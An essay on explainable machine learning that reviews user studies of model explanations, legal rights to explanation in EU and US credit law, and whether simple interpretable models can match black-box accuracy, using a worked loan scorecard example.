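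Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again did not differ significantly (p = 0.2).

The results for error detection were more surprising. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overprices because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. A participant who noticed the problem should have estimated a price well below the model's.

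| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of seeing the weights on estimates for this apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | About 0.2 standard deviations closer to the bad prediction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | About 0.3 closer |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the participants received a warning about unusual apartments | About 0.4 closer without the warning, no significant difference with it |

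Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that participants in the first two experiments gave their own price while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the weights guessed the model's inflated figure more accurately, which may have raised their own estimates. But the effect remained when the fourth experiment removed that step. The weights may also have overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout.

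The warning's success fits the overload account, but the fourth experiment displayed only a formula with two weights, which seems too little to overload anyone. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area, when the apartment looks odd only to someone who compares bathrooms with bedrooms. Either way, the harm is modest and depends on the setting, since it did not appear when people formed their own view first.

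### Trees, formulas and black boxes

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to work out a model's output for one input and then for a slightly changed input. Participants succeeded at both tasks with decision trees and logistic regression, but only at the first with neural networks. This agrees with Lipton's remark that a person could run a compact network by hand, and suggests that doing so may teach them little about how the output would change with the input.

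Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, came to a less favourable conclusion about simple models. They ran two studies with 168 people each. One was with school staff and used a model that predicts which students will fail. The other was with people who work in real estate and used a model that predicts which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree with its diagram, or a linear regression with its formula) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. Every participant also received a ranking of the features by overall importance.

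Participants first predicted the model's output for a student or house, and later named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, but particular models did. Participants predicted the output best with a random forest, without SHAP in the education study and with SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important feature with the decision tree, because many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though a different feature ranked first.

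These results don't establish that black boxes are as easy to understand. Each group gave about 160 answers per task, so a real difference of ten percentage points would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. Teachers can also guess that a student with earlier failures will fail again without knowing anything about the model. And the black boxes came with a ranking of their features, which is itself an explanation.

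Bell and colleagues admit that the second task was also confusing. They showed participants one student or house but asked about the model as a whole, and the most important feature for one case can differ from the most important feature for the whole model, as it does for Ana.

They attribute their findings partly to confusion. About a third of the responses described the system as confusing, and in the education study the confused participants were worse at predicting outputs, except those of the random forest without SHAP. But people may call a task confusing because they are struggling with it. The paper is also inconsistent about which models confused people more. Its results section reports that participants found the interpretable ones significantly more confusing, but its discussion says there was no difference on any of the four measures.

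The most useful finding is that many people who read the tree diagram wrongly thought that position in the tree showed importance. A sentence of instruction might not correct this, since these participants had already received one.

### LIME, anchors, boundary paths and prototypes on the same tests

Explanations of complex models have to pass the same tests. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. They identified two ways a simulation test can go wrong. If people predict the output for the same case LIME explained, they can read the answer off the explanation, which includes the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can succeed by guessing the correct answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on new or altered cases, and chose cases so that the model was wrong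 as often as it was right.

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The models were neural networks that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered cases, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

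The decision-boundary method in this comparison shows a series of small edits that turn the case into one with the other label, with the model's score at each step. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations, with the 95% margin of error. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

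| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy before) | 63% | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Prototypes | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) | −2.6 (±9.6) | +9.5 (±8.6) |
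| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The margins of error are wide enough that several methods might well help by five or ten points. Hase and Bansal themselves advise caution about the results.

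Participants answered the same questions twice, and no control group did so without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. The prototype method is its own neural network, so people who tested it were predicting the behavior of a slightly different model from everyone else.

For the same reason, the table can't show whether rules or examples work better. Anchors did a little better on forward tests and prototypes on counterfactual ones, but the differences are well within the margins of error.

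One failure shows why text is hard. The model rated a sentence that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. The altered sentence replaced three words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", and the rating became negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered sentence. LIME listed five words, including all three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, which suggested that the changes would have little effect. Only seven of 13 responses were correct.

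Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether participants then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is a good reason to give less weight to studies that only ask people whether they found an explanation helpful, though it doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

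### Feature importance against similar cases

Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *LEAFAGE*, found a sharper conflict between the explanations people like and those that help them. They recruited 114 crowd workers, of whom 86 passed the attention checks. A model used five features to label houses as high or low in value. Participants saw the model's label for a house with a chart of feature importance, similar houses from both classes, both kinds of explanation, or no explanation. They then predicted the label of another, similar house.

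| Explanation | How well people felt they understood (1 to 5) | Score for predicting the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

Feature importance made people feel they understood more, but they predicted significantly worse with it than with no explanation, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The other three scores did not differ significantly from one another, so examples didn't measurably help. Adhikari and colleagues suspect the test was too easy to show a benefit, which is plausible since people did well without an explanation.

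Feature importance probably did badly because the chart showed the size of each feature's weight multiplied by its value, but not the sign. For Ana's file on the scorecard, it would show 10 for income, 6 for credit history and 6 for missed payments, and she couldn't tell from it that the missed payment counted against her. Participants complained that they couldn't tell what value of a feature would change the prediction. LIME, as Hase and Bansal presented it, kept the signs and the starting value, and was the only method with a significant gain on tables of data. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against this chart than against attributions in general.

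### Judging whether a decision was fair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can judge a model's fairness better from a description of the whole model or from an explanation of one decision. They trained a logistic regression on the Broward County data to predict reoffending, with race as an input. For 23 people in the test data, all very close to the decision boundary, changing race alone would have changed the prediction.

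160 crowd workers each judged six defendants, two of them from this affected group, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the prediction was fair. Each saw one of four explanations:

- the weight of every feature, drawn as a row of plus or minus signs
- the percentage of people in each category, such as each age group, who had the same label
- the changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction
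- the percentage of identical past cases with the same label, or the nearest case if there was none

The first two explanations describe the whole model or its training data, and the last two concern one defendant. Half the participants saw predictions from a second model, trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight for race from 0.177 to −0.036.

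Participants rated predictions for the affected defendants as clearly less fair. This gap was larger among people who saw which changes would reverse the prediction than among people who saw the weights (p = 0.02). The evidence for a corresponding difference between people who saw past cases and people who saw the weights was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

The scorecard illustrates why the weights are less effective. Suppose the lender took half a point off for living in a certain district. The deduction would change the outcome only for residents who would otherwise score at least 15 but less than 15.5. A reader of the formula can see that district counts, but has to compute an applicant's score to discover that she was refused the loan because of it. An applicant who is told "if you lived elsewhere, you would have passed" learns this without computing anything.

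This supports the third view of explanation, even for a model that most researchers would call interpretable. But it isn't quite a test of the model as its own explanation, because Dodge and colleagues rounded the weights to 11 levels, which made the exact score impossible to calculate.

Participants' prior opinions strongly affected their judgments of fairness. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the unadjusted model as less fair than the adjusted one. The researchers had expected the statement about changes to be most effective for affected defendants under the unadjusted model. This effect was not significant (p = 0.66) until they accounted for opinions about race (p = 0.03), so it needs confirmation. People who already trusted machine learning also rated predictions as fairer when they saw the weights. An explanation can therefore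 raise someone's opinion of a model without showing them anything right or wrong about it.

### Later research

More recent findings are inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several studies in which explanations did not significantly improve non-experts' performance. In one, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explaining its predictions did not significantly improve performance over showing only its confidence. The same overview cites a 2024 survey of user studies in which Rong and colleagues found that results on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance often disagreed.

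Other experiments did find benefits. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method that proposes which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Participants who received explanations performed better, understood the system better and trusted it more, with no extra mental effort and no sign of relying on it too much. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports better performance. Better performance alone does not show better understanding, because people can do better by following good advice.

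That distinction matters for images. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), experiments have shown that clearly wrong explanations can do harm. In one, people classified buildings by architectural style, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate both with the AI and on their own afterwards. But these studies measured people's accuracy when they worked with the AI, so the explanations may have changed their trust in it rather than their understanding of the model. People can also judge a picture for themselves, which may make up for a poor explanation.

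The experiments also compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, so they don't test Rudin's argument about surrogates, which concerns an explanation that is right 90% of the time. They don't show how much fidelity a surrogate could lose before its readers understood the model less well.

Experiments with people are slow, and some researchers now use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues that these models can bypass the explanations. If so, a correct prediction from a model doesn't show that the explanation helped.

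### Whether the results apply to trained users

Results from crowd workers who earn a few dollars for an unfamiliar task may not hold for professionals who use one model every day. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that results might differ for experts, other models and other fields. They chose apartment prices because many people have thought about buying a home, though few have practised adding up eight weighted features.

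The reply is weaker for the people affected by a model's decisions. Ana is not a trained user, and she will probably read her explanation only once. Crowd workers are a reasonable substitute for her, although they have less reason to concentrate because they have no loan at stake.

This objection is more convincing for loan officers, doctors and judges, and the experiments with better-qualified participants only partly answer it. Hase and Bansal's undergraduates had relevant training and passed a screening test, yet most explanations gave them no clear benefit. However, they had first seen each method that day, and in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 cases. Bell and colleagues' participants worked in the right fields, but they spent only about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, and their decisions didn't affect real students or houses.

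How Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment is a small piece of evidence that expertise matters. They looked at the model's weights and noticed that adding $350,000 per bathroom would give a wrong prediction when there were too many bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers find the error in advance, but it made crowd workers less likely to correct it.

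People can also learn a short formula quickly. In a pilot study, participants gave an estimate for each apartment before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions, presumably because they had begun to use its weights themselves.

Few studies follow this kind of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of how well people perform with AI, includes only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and six of those involved no explanations. In medicine, where users are more likely to be trained, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies that measured whether people understood the model's behaviour, 23 that measured how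 well they did the task, and only two that measured whether they were willing to hand control to the system.

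## Whether a person affected by a decision is owed the model or a reason

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people who build a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with the law, while a person subject to its decisions asks whether it treats her fairly and what she could do differently next time. The scorecard fully explains how the model decides, but it is less clear that it explains why she was refused rather than accepted. Lawmakers have mostly required that second explanation instead of disclosure of the model.

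### The question an applicant asks

The case for giving reasons relies on research into how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that people ask why one event (the fact) happened instead of another they had expected (the foil). People rarely expect the complete cause. They pick one or two causes out of many, and the foil affects which ones.

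One of his examples is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

Ana's refusal has several possible foils too. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts with another outcome, another object and another time. Suppose that last year Ana had the same income, five years of credit history and no missed payments, so she scored 15 and passed.

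| Ana's question | Comparison | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me rather than accept me? | Any score of 15 or more | Income, history or the missed payment, since changing any one of them could have been enough |
| Why did it refuse me when it accepted that applicant? | (8, 12, 1), who scored 22 | 6 points for income and 6 for history |
| Why did it refuse me this year when it accepted me last year? | (5, 5, 0), who scored 15 | The missed payment, which cost 6 points, while another year of history added 1 |

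The missed payment fully explains why Ana did better last year, but it can't explain why the other applicant did better than Ana, because that applicant also missed a payment.

All these answers can be derived from the formula, but having the formula doesn't settle which one to give. Miller would call handing it over causal attribution, or listing causes, which he insists is not yet an explanation. He thinks that for most AI models a lay person couldn't interpret such a list, however it was presented. That doubt applies less to a formula with three terms and small whole-number weights, although Ana would still have to know which comparison she wanted.

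Asking why Ana was refused rather than accepted also narrows the explanation less than it seems to. The lender's model has only two labels, so "accepted" just means "not refused". Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Zachary Lipton who wrote about interpretability), who argues that explaining why something happened rather than not happening amounts to giving all its causes. Ana's question is of this kind, so all three of her features belong in the answer. To narrow it, someone has to supply a particular comparison, such as another applicant or a typical one.

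According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most researchers in this field hold that every why-question has a foil, an alternative that did not happen. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that people who are just curious often ask for a plain causal account. But they accept that people typically ask contrastive questions about unexpected events, which a refusal would be for many applicants.

A more serious problem is that this research shows which explanations people find natural, not which ones they are owed. Miller describes people's selection of causes as biased. He also says that when the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation could in some cases matter more than the true cause. A lender that wants fewer complaints has an incentive to favor convincing reasons over true ones, so applicants' satisfaction with the reason they got can't be the only legal test.

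### Why an approximation is a poor substitute

Mittelstadt and colleagues use Miller's findings to argue against giving surrogate models to lay people. They think most methods in explainable AI produce something closer to a scientific model than to an everyday explanation. Defenders of surrogates also compare them to scientific models, but Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that only people who know a surrogate's limits can rely on it.

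An expert who knows these limits can use a surrogate model as a "do it yourself kit" for answering what-if questions, but an applicant unaware of them has to work out the answer herself and may get it wrong.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, which avoid this problem because they need no surrogate. They had proposed the method themselves the year before, but they acknowledge its main weakness. A single counterfactual may have nothing to do with what the person wants to know, such as whether the decision was justified. They also warn that whoever chooses the explanation can use it to discourage people from contesting a decision. So they want explanations to be part of an exchange in which the person can ask further questions and argue back.

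The scorecard is exact for every input, so only Miller's point about selection counts against giving it to Ana. The lender could address that point by sending her a reason as well.

### The EU Court of Justice on formulas

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the choice between a formula and a reason in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

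An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that CK needed much more:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right, since people can't effectively dispute a decision, or give their own view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it.

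The ruling is compatible with the view that a simple model explains itself, although it often counts against answering a request by sending an algorithm. The Court objected to formulas that people can't understand, and the judgment refers to a "complex" one. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits that adjective and rejects the mere communication of an algorithm, but the press release is an unofficial summary. A lender could reasonably argue that the scorecard's one line, sent with Ana's figures and worked through to 10, is concise and intelligible. The weights alone would be a weaker answer, because Ana has to be able to understand which of her data the lender used and how.

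The words "actually applied" matter for surrogates, which the Court did not discuss. A rule that refuses everyone from one district might match all the scorecard's decisions, but the lender did not apply that rule. Offering it as the explanation would seem to breach the ruling, however high its fidelity.

The press release adds that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court offers it as one suitable method and doesn't require it. The lender could give Ana any of her three single-feature counterfactuals, but it would have to tell Ben that changing any single figure would not have changed the result.

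An explanation that CK can understand may still be false, which is why the expert wanted the list of other people's scores. The Court did not give CK a right to see it. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, emphasises that companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. CK may therefore have to trust someone else to check that the explanation is true.

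These GDPR rights concern decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A credit agency could once have argued that it only computes a score and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* recounts an earlier case in which the Court held that producing the score can itself be the decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

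Lenders in the United States must give reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress transferred most of the responsibility for the regulation from the Federal Reserve Board to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued its own version, Part 1002, in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The Board's version, *Part 202*, was still in the federal code in July 2026.

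The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The text quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a discussion among bankers, says that telling applicants only that they failed to achieve a qualifying score is insufficient. So "You scored 10 and needed 15" would not be enough for Ana, even though it describes precisely how the lender decided.

The official interpretation, printed with the regulation in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, describes two ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants. Ana's main reason is her missed payment by the first method and her short credit history by the second, as her two sets of attributions showed.

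The comparison with applicants at the pass mark fits Ana's question better, but the interpretation accepts both methods, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give her different main reasons. A lender could avoid the problem by listing every feature if there were only three, but with thirty it would have to leave some out, and the method would determine which ones she heard about.

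Neither method shows whether correcting the stated reason would have changed the decision. Compared with applicants at the pass mark, Ben is 5 points short on income, 5 on history and 15 on missed payments. Compared with all applicants, he is 6, 10 and 15 points short. Both methods make missed payments the main reason for his refusal, but he would still have been refused with a perfect payment record. A US notice could lead him to think otherwise. The kind of statement the EU Court suggests would correct that impression but wouldn't tell him that he lost the most points on missed payments, so he would benefit from having both the notice and the statement.

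### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

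The wording doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it seems to cover cases that the GDPR right may not, such as when a loan officer considers a score and then makes up her own mind.

Under Article 86, the person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is a right to reasons rather than to the model, but Article 86 is less specific than the US rules about what the reasons must contain. It does not include the US ban on citing a failed score, and it does not specify a comparison group. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, and a bank that buys its scores from another company may not know enough about the model to explain much.

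It is not straightforward to say when this right takes effect. *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Council of the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for high-risk systems in Annex III.

It is less clear that the right to an explanation, in Article 86, was postponed with them. SRD Rechtsanwälte explain in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the amendments postpone only individual obligations and certain categories of system. Kennedys wrote in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the original proposal would delay Chapter III, which contains the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on this reading it has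 applied since August 2026.

But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A lender could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant can therefore rely on Article 86 with much more confidence from 2 December 2027.

### What individual reasons leave out

Everything these laws give Ana concerns her own case. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single decisions provide no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable. This is the best argument for giving auditors, courts and researchers more than a collection of reasons for single decisions.

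Suppose a lender uses the scorecard but deducts 9 points instead of 6 for each missed payment by applicants from one district. An applicant there with (6, 10, 1) scores 13, and the lender refuses her. Someone with the same file in another district scores 16 and passes. The lender can truthfully tell the first applicant that her missed payment was the main reason and that she would have passed without it. The lender could give every refused applicant in the district a true reason of this kind without revealing the extra deduction.

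Under the EU Court's ruling, an honest lender would have to reveal that it used her address. If the lender concealed this, she would have little chance of finding out. Pooling explanations with other refused applicants might not help much, because the most revealing comparison is with someone who passed. Outsiders may also need many cases to find a contradiction, according to the results on auditing local explanations. But anyone who could read the model would see the two deductions immediately.

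But having the model isn't always enough. If incomes are lower in one neighbourhood, the ordinary scorecard may refuse a much larger share of its residents. Each person's reason would be true and the formula would treat everyone alike, but neither would show the difference in refusal rates. An auditor would need the lender's records of whom it accepted and refused and where they lived. Researchers in the COMPAS dispute had the reverse problem, because they had the records but not the model. An auditor needs the model and the records to find both kinds of unfairness.

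The law partly recognises this. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities obtain any information they need for their tasks, and trade secrets that the company withholds from CK can still go to an authority or a court. But that procedure starts with one person's request and serves to decide what she may see, not to review how the agency treats everyone. Independent researchers get no right to the model from the GDPR's right of access, Regulation B's notices or Article 86.

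Auditors can also learn a lot from a model they can't read, provided they can run it. They could change only the district in each applicant's file and count how many labels change, which would expose the extra deduction even in a deep network. They would have more trouble finding a deduction they hadn't thought to test for.

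## Whether complex models can be replaced by models that explain themselves

Auditors would have an easier job if lenders used models that people could read. Lundberg and Lee's claim that a model can be its own best explanation covers only simple models, so its practical importance depends on how often a simple model predicts well enough to replace a complex one.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin expects this to happen often, because many different models tend to fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose loss L, or average error on the training data, is within a chosen tolerance θ of the best model's:

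L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ

Suppose the best model a lender can find in a class of models misclassifies 200 of 1,000 past borrowers. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 210. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Semenova and colleagues give two conditions under which it must contain one. The loss must be smooth, so that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly, and every complex model must have a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a good model and everything within some distance of it, it also contains any simple model within that distance.

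The second condition is important because a scorecard with three terms can't closely approximate a formula that depends equally on thirty unrelated features, however many accurate formulas there are. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it plausible that a simpler accurate model exists, but that model may still have many terms.

Semenova and colleagues also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. But real simple models aren't a random sample. Additive models, for example, all leave out interactions between features, so they would all fail on a problem that requires them.

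Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. If illness or redundancy often decides whether a borrower repays, two people with identical files can have different outcomes, and no model can predict both correctly. Noise also makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, which leads developers to choose simpler classes. A larger share of the models in those classes is good. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), this is because the total number of models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex.

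Researchers usually can't measure the Rashomon set directly, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching for a simple model. If they all perform about equally well on new data, the set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed.

Rudin saw this pattern while predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Power engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly. In the company FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

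### The three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin compares COMPAS with the short CORELS rule list for predicting arrest, and reports that on the Broward County data the two had similar error rates, both for people who were rearrested and for people who were not. CORELS took less than a minute to find a list with the best possible combination of accuracy and size.

This is good evidence that courts weren't getting extra accuracy from a longer, secret calculation. It is weaker evidence that simple models can replace machine learning, because experts, not a standard learning algorithm, designed COMPAS. The list also had a local advantage, since CORELS learned it from Broward County records. But Rudin cites two other studies of reoffending in which interpretable models were about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods. Her theory also predicts this result, because rearrest is a noisy outcome.

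She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could check that a company had tried a reasonable set of methods without deciding whether some undiscovered simple model exists.

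### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons use the explainable boosting machine as the interpretable model. It is a generalized additive model that learns a curve for each feature from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features. The models it is compared with include boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks pretrained on many datasets. Given a new set of labelled cases, a tabular foundation model can predict further cases without retraining.

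*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark of 51 datasets, which its creators selected from 1,053 candidates according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). These were some of its first results, for methods whose settings the researchers had tuned and whose predictions they had averaged over several versions of the model:

| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
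| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | tabular foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, depends on how often one method beats another. LightGBM's lead of 240 points over the additive model means it should do better on about 80% of datasets. A method's improvability is the average percentage by which its error would fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. If the best error is 0.100, a method with an improvability of 8.3% has an error of about 0.109, and one with 14.4% has an error of about 0.117. A single additive model, the version a person could read, had a slightly worse improvability of 15.0%.

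The additive model has not caught up since. A later TabArena table in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 99 methods, counting different settings of the same method separately. The best version of the explainable boosting machine had an average rank of 65 and an improvability of 16.4%. This suggests that the gap to the best methods has widened, although the two tables may not cover the same datasets.

Other comparisons are much closer. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, had the best average rank, 2.75, ahead of LightGBM with 2.80 and XGBoost with 3.20. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the explainable boosting machine's lead was clearer on those.

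*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that three models scored almost the same on a large health survey. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.005 as negligible. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

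Black boxes also differ from one another in accuracy. TabPFN's developers claim in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium size. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) supports this claim, reporting average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a hospital dataset, and the results were similar on eICU, another hospital dataset. A developer who chose TabPFN-3 over XGBoost for these hospital data would have lost far more accuracy than the health survey's researchers would lose by choosing an additive model.

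### Two readings of the gaps

In Rudin's view, the gaps are too small to justify a model that nobody can understand. Elo ratings and ranks can exaggerate them, because a method that loses by a thousandth on every dataset comes last. Small gains in published comparisons may also come from the extra care researchers take with their own method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns about this bias, and the warning applies to several of the papers above, including those that introduce interpretable methods.

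Someone who favours complex models can answer that the additive model is clearly behind on TabArena in improvability, which measures the size of the errors, as well as in rank. A lender with millions of customers might reasonably care about a modest reduction in error, and so might the customers the less accurate model would wrongly refuse.

The explainable boosting machine is also hard to count as simple. In the comparison of 40 datasets, it had an average of 2,278 components on the real data, mostly entries in the tables that store its curves. A person can still work out one applicant's score, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. The more compact methods in that comparison had between 94 and 140 components, which is still far more than the scorecard's three. Two of them had an AUC that was on average 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the leading methods, so they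 ranked 6 to 14 more pairs of cases wrongly out of every 1,000.

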